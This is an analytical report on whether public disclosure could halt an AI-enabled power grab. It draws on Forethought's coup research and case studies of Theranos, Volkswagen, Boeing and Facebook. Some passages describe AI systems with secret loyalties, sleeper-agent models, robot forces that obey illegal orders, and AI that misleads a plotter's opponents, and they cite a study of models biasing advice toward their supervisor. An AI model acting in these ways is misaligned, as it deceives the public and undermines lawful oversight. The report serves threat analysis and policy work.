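# Whether public exposure would stop an AI-backed power grab

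## What is being asked, and how to judge it

Exposure, also called disclosure, means making evidence of a hidden scheme public. An insider, a journalist, an auditor or an opponent can do it. It often works against companies, because a company depends on other people being willing to deal with it. Theranos, an American blood-testing firm, lost its business once nobody trusted its tests. Disclosure also forced recalls and settlements on Volkswagen and Boeing, which needed buyers and regulators' approval.

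A group that commands sufficiently powerful AI might not need anyone's trust. If AI systems do its research, run its factories and operate its weapons, customers and staff cannot stop it by leaving. This report asks whether public exposure would still prevent such a group from taking over a state. The answer depends a good deal on how far the group has got when it is exposed.

Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, published a long account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has since voiced the same worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warned of "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors".

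### The terms

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state, or of comparable power, without lawful authority. The term covers both the military coup, in which officers seize key buildings and declare themselves in charge, and the slower executive coup, in which a head of state strips away the courts, the legislature and other checks one at a time. "Comparable power" includes a company's power to dictate to a government without formally replacing it.

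Decisive AI capability is AI strong enough, and held exclusively enough, that its holder can overcome the opposition of everyone else, including the state. Exclusivity matters because a very strong system gives its holder no advantage over rivals who have one just as good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the related phrase "decisive strategic advantage" and warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. A less capable AI can also be decisive because of its role in the army. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that a president whose military robots obey only the president needs no superhuman strategist, because the strategy is obvious.

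Halting a scheme means making the wrongdoers give it up or lose the means to carry it out. An essential supporter is a person or body whose continued cooperation the scheme needs, such as a regulator, a chip supplier or an army unit. Even soldiers who have won a coup need such supporters. Davidson told AXRP that Ghana's military government handed power back after dissatisfaction had spread through much of society, because the country could not function well without the people who no longer wanted to cooperate. He added that sufficiently powerful AI might let a future junta replace those people.

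A plot reaches the point of independence when it no longer needs anyone whom a disclosure could turn against it. It can pass this point while still relying on many people, if they already know the truth and approve. A company might own AI that could in theory defeat an army and still not have reached this point, because its data centres depend on chips, electricity and repairs from firms that would stop supplying it if they learned of the plot.

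That gap keeps the question from being trivial. If a united group's hold on decisive AI capability were complete and secure, exposure could not stop it, because decisive capability is defined as enough to overcome all opposition. The disclosures to judge are therefore those made earlier, while the group is still acquiring the capability or still depends on outsiders to keep it.

### Four outcomes that people run together

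When someone says that exposure "worked", they may mean that the wrongdoers abandoned the scheme, that others removed them from their positions, that the scheme was delayed, or that a court punished them afterwards. Abandoning the scheme clearly stops it. Removing the wrongdoers stops it only if they also lose the means to carry it out. For example, a board might dismiss a chief executive who had secretly made the company's AI obey them, but leave copies of that AI running in the army, where they would still obey the former executive.

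Delay is harder to judge, because it gives opponents time to organise but also gives the plotters' AI time to improve, and there is no general reason to expect opponents to gain more. Later punishment is even weaker evidence that exposure can stop a power grab. A court can convict plotters whose attempt failed for another reason, such as troops not turning up. Conviction also requires a court whose orders someone will enforce, and a successful power grab removes that enforcement.

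### Three routes to power

Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that such AI would make a coup easier in three ways.

An AI workforce loyal to a single leader could free that leader from depending on people. Dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, unless AI that follows the dictator's commands can perform the state's key functions. This dependence could disappear without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the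 head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots later carry out an illegal order. Amodei notes that trained humans would be more likely to resist such orders. Once in power, the ruler could replace striking workers with AI, and then the allies who had helped with the coup.

Some evidence points to a milder tendency in current systems. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories and found that giving a model a supervisor biased its recommendations towards that supervisor's personal interests. Nobody had told the models to do this, and explicit instructions to act objectively did not remove the bias. Giving slanted advice to a chief executive is very different from obeying an order to arrest a parliament, so the result provides little direct evidence about coups. But it suggests that developers cannot assume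 a model will be neutral between its supervisor and everyone else.

Another route is to give an AI system a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. For example, a chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could tell that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into its successors, until one passes the army's tests and ends up running its weapons. The chief executive might be the only human who ever knows. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

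Exposure is also most useful against secret loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a new test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and find the loyalty, "and then the game's up". He also saw practical obstacles to such a plot, because an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, and one company's AI would have to keep all of them controllable while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws.

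The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems, where a few executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves and use it to work on weapons, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. Forethought argues that anyone who tried to raise a private army today would need many workers over a long period, and the state would notice and shut the project down. AI that handled both design and manufacture would remove the visible signs, along with the workers who might have talked. In an accompanying scenario, a company builds factories on a vast scale and staffs them with general-purpose robots. When the government, worried about monopoly, moves to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials. The factories were never secret, but by the time the government learned what they could be used for, it could no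 longer respond.

These routes reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access can give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else has the skill to detect. Those systems can then perform badly for everyone except the leader and give the leader's opponents misleading advice. People who learned of a plot might therefore seek guidance from an AI that was secretly loyal to the plotters.

The plotters would not need the whole army. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when the rest stayed out of it, and Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a tenth of the forces might be enough if the others did nothing in the confusion.

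These are possibilities, and there are reasons to doubt them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why the available correction mechanisms fail. Exposure is one of those mechanisms, so assuming that it fails would beg the question. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is worried about the problem, but its *Extreme power concentration* also lists ways power could stay spread out. For instance, more companies might reach the frontier, or a burst of AI-driven AI research might stall and let slower developers catch up. Nobody would then hold decisive AI capability, and an exposed plotter would face opponents with comparable tools.

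### Who might attempt it

Exposure threatens some plotters far more than others. The head of an AI company who acts against the state starts with exclusive access to the AI systems because the company makes them. But they have no lawful claim to command an army, so they have to hide any loyalty built into the army's AI. Early discovery could end the plan. Corporate coups in strong states have few precedents. Davidson could cite only cases such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country, and Amodei only the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, when firms captured states or took on some of their functions.

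A head of state can carry out much of a power grab in the open, justifying each step on the grounds that the commander-in-chief ought to command military robots, for example, or that an emergency calls for speed. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that such a leader runs no risk of getting caught, because nothing is hidden. Opponents would then have little to disclose, and they would lack agreement that the leader had crossed a line, because executive coups blur that line. Davidson's example was Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state without any single obvious break. Even so, a head of state may have particular secrets whose exposure would matter. In one Forethought scenario, a leader attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers.

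Company heads and officials might also act together. 80,000 Hours imagines a United States that places all AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. The leading company holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Six years after the company's first breakthrough, its executives steer every major decision through systems that draft the proposals and filter the news the public reads. This looks like the worst case for exposure, because the company provides concealment, the state provides legal authority, and an insider who took evidence to the government would be giving it to a participant. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI and that each needs checks. Such a partnership would remove the check that each might have placed on the other.

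### Four questions to ask of any case

Forethought recommends transparency because it allows more people to notice a risk, learn about it and intervene, with legal protection for whistleblowers as a failsafe. Noticing and learning do not stop anyone, so the value of a disclosure rests on the intervention. Whether one would come, and succeed, can be broken into four questions:

1. What does the scheme still need from others? The answer should be a list of named firms, offices and units, with a note of how soon AI could replace each.
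2. Would they believe the disclosure? The plotters will deny it, and may control the systems that people use to check.
3. Would they act together? This usually takes common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A soldier who hates a coup may still go along with it if every other soldier seems to support it.
4. Would they act before the point of independence? The relevant quantity is the response time, the interval between the disclosure and the act that takes away the wrongdoers' means.

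If the answer to the first question is "nothing", the other three don't matter. Otherwise exposure has to get through all three, and the chance of that can be much lower than the chance of getting through any one. Suppose a scheme still has essential supporters, and there is an 80 per cent chance that people believe the exposure, an 80 per cent chance that they act together if they believe it, and an 80 per cent chance that they act in time if they do both. The chance of a halt is then about 51 per cent, even if timely action always succeeds.

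Each corporate or political case below includes the same facts: what someone disclosed, who the essential supporters were, who controlled armed force, how long the response took, and which of the four outcomes followed. Armed force is relevant even to the corporate cases, because Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing had none and the state that investigated them had no reason to doubt that its own forces would obey.

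## How exposure worked at Theranos, Volkswagen, Boeing and Facebook

The four cases differ in who, if anyone, made the wrongdoers stop, and in how much disclosure contributed. Theranos closed within three years of the first newspaper report. Volkswagen held out for about a year and a half after university researchers measured the pollution its software concealed. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying until a second aircraft crashed, even though the public already knew about its faulty software. The annual revenue of Facebook's parent company grew 70 per cent in the four years after a former employee released its internal research.

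Famous cases are a poor guide to how often exposure works, because warnings that changed nothing mostly stay unknown. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable ones, and they warn that such lists include only people whose reports succeeded. Even among those 30, 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation. The four companies can therefore help explain how exposure stops a scheme, but they can't be used to estimate its success rate.

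### Theranos

Theranos told investors that its portable machine could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Such claims brought it a valuation of $9 billion, according to Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018). To keep operating, the company needed money from investors, a federal certificate for its laboratory, and the shops of the pharmacy chain Walgreens, where patients gave their blood.

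The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, eventually charged Theranos, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani with fraud. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Theranos's blood-testing machine could do only a small number of tests, and the company ran most patients' samples on other manufacturers' equipment. Theranos had told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but it took in a little more than $100,000.

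Employees noticed problems long before investors did. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the board, wrote to Holmes in early 2014 about failed quality checks and got a contemptuous reply from Balwani. He wrote to New York's health department under a false name, and then resigned. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies laboratories. Its inspectors went to the company's laboratory in Newark, California, that month. So the inspection that caused most of the harm to Theranos had already started when *The Wall Street Journal* published John Carreyrou's first report on 15 October 2015.

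Holmes denied the report on television the same day. Walgreens said it would open no more Theranos centres for the time being, but it kept the 40 or so it already had. Walgreens changed course after the inspectors reported. In January 2016 the agency announced that practices at Newark put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Walgreens stopped sending samples there. In June Walgreens ended the partnership, so Theranos lost most of its patients. The agency revoked the laboratory's certificate in July and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. By October the company had given up its laboratories and was laying off about 340 people.

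Walgreens, Theranos's most valuable partner, stayed after a newspaper published allegations against the company in October 2015. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so Walgreens had to choose between two accounts, and it had staked money and its reputation on Theranos's. It left only after a government inspector confirmed the story with an official finding that patients were in danger, which made Theranos's account impossible to defend. The reporting did matter, but it was not sufficient on its own, though the case is usually described as a triumph of journalism.

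Holmes kept control of the company even then. At the end of 2017, a lender agreed to provide another $100 million. She gave up her voting majority only in March 2018, 29 months after the first article, as part of a settlement. Under its terms she also returned 18.9 million shares, paid $500,000 and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company, without admitting or denying the charges. Theranos dissolved that September.

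Punishment took longer. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges in June 2018, after a two-and-a-half-year investigation prompted by the *Journal*'s articles, according to Fox News' *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes charged with fraud by SEC*. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to just over 11 years and him to nearly 13. The legal process is still going on. Balwani has asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction, according to Law360's *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) covers Holmes's request for clemency, which she made with almost six years left to serve. Faheid (2026) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* that she has since won approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027.

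Theranos never voluntarily gave up the scheme. It stopped because others took away the means to continue.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's case is a clearer test, because the evidence was public long before it had any effect. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law.

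No carmaker may sell a new model in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board issues its own approval for that state. The EPA does not certify cars with defeat devices. The two regulators were therefore essential, though unknowing, supporters of Volkswagen's scheme. In the statement of facts it agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice as part of a guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted its managers knew that they could not sell the cars if they told the regulators the truth.

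Engineers objected to the software from the start. In 2006 several took their doubts to a senior manager, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, when the software was causing parts to fail, engineers used a document to explain the problem to two more managers, who both told them to destroy it. The engineers then improved the cheating software by having it use the angle of the steering wheel to detect a test, since nobody steers a car on a test bench. The agreed facts mention no employee who told a regulator during those years.

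In spring 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, published road tests of three vehicles. Two were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the emissions limits that they met in the laboratory. The tests did not reveal the cause, and Volkswagen employees took advantage of this by blaming driving patterns and technical faults. In December 2014 the company recalled about 500,000 cars for a supposed repair. A software update from about that time, which Volkswagen described as an improvement, also used the steering wheel's position to help the cars detect emissions tests more precisely and cheat on them.

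California tested recalled cars between May and July 2015 to check the repair, found little improvement and showed Volkswagen the results on 8 July. The two agencies then said they would not approve the 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. Congressional staff dated this refusal to August in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015). The agreed facts suggest that the agencies threatened to withhold approval before 27 July, when managers received a briefing they had requested because of the threat.

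On 18 August managers approved a script for the next day's meeting with California regulators. It hid the software in order to win approval for the 2016 models. At the meeting one employee ignored the script and told the regulators that the cars treated their emissions differently on the road than in tests. On 3 September a manager formally admitted the defeat device, while pretending that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the matter public on 18 September, and the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned five days later.

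#### How much the refusal did

Volkswagen did not admit the truth for more than a year after the measurements were published, but it confessed within about six weeks of the refusal. The script is also direct evidence that the managers were thinking about approval in August 2015. Diana DeGette, a member of Congress, drew the same conclusion at an October 2015 hearing, where she told Volkswagen's American chief that the company had been "essentially forced to come clean" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations*, 2016).

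An earlier refusal failed to get the truth from Volkswagen, which counts against giving the later one all the credit. In January 2015 California told the company that it would not approve the 2016 versions of a larger, 3.0-litre engine until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that developed it, confirmed that the engine did not have the same problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely said in a presentation that it did not, and California approved the cars the next day. Volkswagen was still denying that the larger engine had the device in November 2015, on the day the EPA issued a second notice of violation, and admitted it 17 days later.

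The difference in the summer was that California had tested the recalled cars itself. By then, measurements had contradicted each of Volkswagen's explanations, and the company had no new one to offer. The employee who did not follow the script also deserves some credit, since the managers had meant to try once more to mislead regulators. Withholding approval gave the company a reason to talk, but without independent tests, a false answer would have been enough to get that approval.

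#### What stopped and what carried on

The EPA's refusal halted American sales of the 2016 diesels, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). DeGette had visited a Denver dealership where diesels had made up almost a quarter of sales and now sat unsold. In the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, officials assured owners that cars already on the road remained legal to drive and resell. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists approved repairs dated from January 2017 to July 2018. Many cars therefore kept polluting for years after exposure had ended the sales.

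Volkswagen itself survived. Its American settlements and penalties came to about $20 billion, based on figures in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, and it accepted three years of outside monitoring. Yet in 2016, the first full year after the admission, it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker.

Courts have been slow to reach the people involved. A US grand jury indicted six executives and employees in January 2017. Police had arrested one of them while he was visiting Miami, and American officials believed the other five were in Germany. German courts convicted Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, in 2023. He received a fine and a suspended prison term, and in May 2025 he was still the highest-ranking executive with a conviction (Fortune, 2025). That month a court in Braunschweig found four more former managers guilty after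 a trial of almost four years (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Winterkorn's trial has stalled because of his health (AP, *German Court Suspends Diesel Scandal Trial of Former Volkswagen CEO*).

A fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in Braunschweig in November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) notes that who was responsible remains unresolved more than eleven years after Volkswagen's admission. The courts would have taken a very long time to stop the sales.

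### Boeing

People often cite Boeing's 737 MAX as another scandal that disclosure brought to an end. The dates do not support that.

The aircraft carried software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot on the programme, persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Later that year he found that the system operated far more widely than he had told the agency, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but neither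 of them corrected the record.

Another warning came from the factory that built the aircraft. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted staff were making mistakes and that production should pause. He added that he now hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, but the company did not pause production.

All of this stayed inside the company until after both crashes, when a House committee published most of it in 2019 and 2020. It can't count as exposure that failed, because nobody outside had the chance to act on it before then.

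The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Within two weeks Boeing had described MCAS to the airlines, and newspapers were reporting that pilots had never heard of it. The FAA ordered a change to the manual. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix. Airlines kept flying it, as did pilots who were now angry with Boeing.

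On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing another 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had called President Trump to argue that the aircraft was safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes.

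The same facts about MCAS had been in the newspapers for four months before the second crash. That crash revealed a pattern that no regulator could blame on one airline's maintenance or one crew's mistakes, and foreign regulators acted on it before the American one did. Despite the disclosure and the crashes, the aircraft kept flying until regulators grounded it. The American grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing had to redesign the software to compare two sensors, and it halted production for several months in 2020.

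Forkner's messages came out in October 2019, when the fleet had been grounded for half a year. They damaged Muilenburg, whom the board dismissed in December, and may also have affected the terms of the aircraft's return. In January 2020, two days before it released more embarrassing messages, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. The disclosures strengthened a regulator that had already grounded the fleet.

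Most of Boeing's customers stayed. Airbus, its only large competitor, had a waiting list years long, and an airline that has trained its crews on one family of aircraft can't cheaply switch to another. In June 2019, while the entire 737 MAX fleet was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them.

The criminal prosecutions produced no convictions. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA, but deferred the case after the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. It negotiated a guilty plea, which a federal judge rejected, and then settled for a new agreement. In November 2025 the judge criticised that agreement but dismissed the charge at the government's request.

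### Facebook

At Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing, somebody had the power to refuse the company something it needed. Facebook in 2021 is a useful contrast because nobody had that power, or at least nobody used it.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of company documents before she left in May 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September, and in October she appeared on television and testified to the Senate. The documents included internal research in which teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse. They also described a programme that exempted prominent users from some of the rules. Few people doubted that the documents were real, because they came from the company itself, although executives argued that reporters had misread the research. The exposure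 was about as strong as one gets, with documentary proof, a named and credible witness, worldwide coverage, and politicians of both parties who were keen to act.

The company paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks. A month later it changed its name to Meta, which it had already been planning to do. Advertisers kept buying. Meta's revenue was $117.9 billion in 2021, $116.6 billion in 2022, $134.9 billion in 2023, $164.5 billion in 2024 and $201 billion in 2025. Apple's restrictions on tracking iPhone users and competition from TikTok for users' time explain the small fall in 2022 better than Haugen's disclosures do. Meta's finance chief expected Apple's restrictions to cost the company about $10 billion that year. The number of people using at least one of Meta's services each day rose from 2.8 billion in September 2021 to almost 3.6 billion at the end of 2025.

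Advertisers had little reason to leave, since the documents did not suggest that their advertisements had stopped selling things. A user who wanted to leave would have had to persuade friends to move as well. No American agency had to approve Instagram's next version before release, so officials could not hold it back as they had Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The remaining option was to sue Meta, which more than 40 states did in October 2023, two years after the disclosure, over features that they said harmed young people.

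Many people cared, including some of the company's employees, but each of them acting alone could deprive the company of very little.

### When trading partners have a reason to leave

Research on share prices suggests a more general explanation for why some exposed companies lose customers. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied all 585 companies that the SEC pursued for false financial statements between 1978 and 2002. They added up how far each company's shares fell, relative to the market, on the days news of the misconduct came out. They then subtracted fines, legal settlements and the part of the fall that merely corrected a price inflated by the false accounts. They treated the remainder as the cost of lost reputation, meaning the future profit investors expected the company to lose because customers would buy less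 and lenders and suppliers would demand better terms.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost on average that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation when the truth came out. A company that had inflated its value by $100 million would therefore lose about $407 million. The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal one, and it was larger in companies that depended on promises no contract could fully spell out, such as good service or reliable quality.

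Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000 in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Shares fell here too, but the loss was about the same size as the fines, damages and clean-up costs, which left almost nothing to attribute to lost reputation.

The usual explanation is that the two kinds of misconduct harm different people. False accounts deceive investors and lenders, who then have good reason to protect themselves from the same company. A factory that poisons a river harms the people downstream, but its customers still get the product they paid for, perhaps at a lower price because the factory saved money on waste treatment. The customers may disapprove, but their own dealings with the company have not become riskier.

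Both studies have limits. The accounting study covers only companies that a regulator caught. It also measures reputational loss as whatever remains after subtracting the other items, so the figure would include the effect of any other bad news that investors learned on the same days. Even so, measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap between reputational losses of seven and a half times the legal penalty and losses of roughly nothing.

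The four companies fit the pattern reasonably well. Theranos had deceived its investors and its retail partner, so they had reason to leave. Facebook's documents concerned harm to teenagers, but its revenue came from advertisers. Boeing had wronged its airline customers as well as their passengers, but the airlines could not switch to another supplier. The studies' explanation therefore needs a second condition, that a trading partner must have an alternative. Volkswagen did both kinds of harm. Most of the people who breathed the exhaust had no dealings with the company, but it had also misled its buyers by selling them diesel cars as "clean" when they were not.

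A power grab looks more like the poisoned river, because its first victims are voters, legislators, judges and rival officials. A firm that sells chips or electricity to the plotters is still paid on time, and may expect to do well under the new rulers. So we can't assume that commercial self-interest would make suppliers leave. They may leave for other reasons. The people who run these firms are also citizens, and they might doubt that a ruler who had overthrown the law would keep honouring contracts. Neither study provides evidence about such motives, because neither included an offence that threatened the trading partners' own country.

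The exception is a secret loyalty. An army that buys an AI system and then learns it will obey its manufacturer has been cheated much as Theranos's partners were, and other buyers would worry about their own copies. Exposure therefore gives customers a strong reason of their own to stop using the product when the plot depends on their trust, but not when it depends on factories and weapons that the plotters already own.

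### Three levers, and what stands behind them

Exposure stopped the companies by prompting trading partners to leave, an official to withhold a licence, or a court to use force. Each of these responses depends on different conditions to work.

Trading partners can leave without anyone's permission, as Walgreens did when it closed the Theranos centres in its shops. Leaving is therefore the only one of the levers that could still work if the wrongdoers controlled the government, although they could then punish firms that left. Partners need a motive to leave and somewhere else to go, and the Theranos case suggests that cautious ones may also wait for an official to confirm what newspapers have reported.

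Withholding a licence is powerful because it puts the burden of acting on the company. The EPA stopped Volkswagen's 2016 models by declining to certify them, without first having to prove in court that the company had cheated, and each week of delay then cost Volkswagen sales. But withholding a certificate works only if somebody enforces the decision. Volkswagen put a label on every engine to show customs officers that the model was certified, because they could otherwise have kept the car out of the country. Selling an uncertified car carried a penalty of up to $37,500, which comes to some $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the first notice. The company obeyed the regulators because customs officers, courts and ultimately police would have enforced their decision.

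The official must also be beyond the wrongdoer's influence. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and it was among the last major authorities to ground the aircraft. China and the European Union, which were less tied to Boeing, grounded it sooner. Volkswagen, a German company, likewise confessed to American regulators. An authority can be weaker than the wrongdoer in some respects if it securely controls something the wrongdoer needs, such as access to a large market. A foreign government might have this kind of leverage over plotters who had captured their own government.

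Courts are the slowest of the three and depend most clearly on force. Holmes gave up control of Theranos because she would otherwise have had to fight the SEC before a judge whose orders the government would enforce. American police could arrest the Volkswagen manager in Miami but not his colleagues in Germany, although the evidence against them was the same.

Licences and courts therefore work only while some authority is stronger than the wrongdoer, at least over what that authority controls. A president who commands a loyal automated army can dismiss the licensing official and ignore the judge, and a company whose AI could defeat the state would have no reason to wait for a certificate. Disclosure can stop such opponents through licensing or the courts only if it comes while the authority is still stronger.

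## Finding out what the scheme still needs from other people

A disclosure gives people a reason to withdraw their help, so it can only stop plotters who still need that help. For a plot inside an AI company, the people to consider are engineers, chip makers, cloud and power suppliers, investors, customers, officials and soldiers. These categories are too broad to settle a real case, because members of the same category can have different interests. For example, a cloud supplier that owns a seventh of the AI company has more to lose by dropping it over a planned coup than a supplier with no stake. An investigator should therefore find out, for each firm, office or unit in these categories, whether the scheme could manage without it, who else could supply the same thing, and whether the disclosure would make it act.

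Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to describe its dependence on others before it could sell shares to the public, which it did in its 318-page prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nothing in the prospectus suggests that anyone at the company is planning a power grab.

### Who can stop a scheme alone, and what nobody can take back

An indispensable supplier, one that nobody else can replace soon enough, can stop the scheme alone. The EPA had that power over Volkswagen because no other body could certify a car for sale across the United States. If the plotters can switch to another supplier, the first one's refusal delays them and costs them money, but it stops them only if every substitute refuses too.

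Suppose that each of three firms has a 60 per cent chance of refusing to supply the plotters, and that each decides independently. If all three sell the same thing, and any one of them could meet the whole need, the scheme stops only if all three refuse, which has about a 22 per cent chance of happening. If they sell three different things and the scheme needs all of them, one refusal is enough, and the chance rises to about 94 per cent. Real firms watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But the example shows why a long list of suppliers can make a scheme either harder or easier to stop, depending on whether the suppliers are substitutes.

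It also matters whether the plotters already have what they need or must keep getting it. They need continuing supplies of electricity and new chips, and customers' continued trust, but they already have installed chips and trained models. Customers who lose faith in a company can stop buying from it, but the chips in its data centre will keep working until somebody seizes them, destroys them or cuts off their power. A trained model is even easier to keep, because it is a file of numbers, its "weights", which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Developers also lose control of a copy that a plotter has hidden.

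A fraud needs other people to keep supplying it. Theranos needed investors' money and patients' blood, and it had little of value once they stopped coming. A power grab may start out just as dependent, but the plotters can turn other people's trust into things they own, and as they do, exposure can take less away from them. For example, investors' money pays for chips, the chips are used to train a better model, and an army that trusts the model installs it in its robots.

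A data centre needs technicians and spare parts because its equipment fails. Meta reported in 2024 that faults had unexpectedly interrupted the training of its Llama 3.1 model, on 16,384 chips, 419 times in 54 days. But a coup may take only days, and most of the chips would outlast it even if a tenth failed every year and nobody replaced them. Plotters who already have enough chips to seize power may therefore not need new ones until they are trying to keep it.

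### Chips, computing power and electricity

Training and running AI models takes enormous computing power, or compute. Anthropic's prospectus says that the company's work "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026, it also agreed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. It spent years building software that moves its work between four families of chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

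Each cloud supplier is replaceable in principle, but a large one would be hard to replace quickly because other AI companies are competing for the same capacity. There are also fewer alternatives further up the supply chain. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD design the four families of chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC relies on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

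TSMC and ASML come closer to being indispensable than any cloud supplier does, but they would find it hard to use that power against a single company. TSMC sells to chip designers, so it could not cut off one AI company without the designers' help unless it stopped supplying everyone. Neither TSMC nor ASML could disable chips that customers had already installed.

Anthropic also plans to rely less on its cloud suppliers by setting up its own data centres. According to Forlini, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. Different outsiders would then be running the data centres, so data-centre operators should stay on the list even when a company says it is getting its own.

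It is uncertain whether they would use them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, but they are also its competitors, investors and customers. Google owns about 14 per cent of the company, a stake that Fortune (2026) valued at roughly $135 billion in June. The stake gives Google a reason to protect Anthropic, but exposure of a plot would destroy much of the stake's value anyway, and Google would gain from losing a rival. Contracts may also slow a supplier down. The investment site InterCapital reports that either side can end the SpaceX agreement of May 2026 with 90 days' notice. A supplier that followed those terms would give the plotters three months' warning. It could break the contract and argue in court later, but its lawyers would want strong evidence first.

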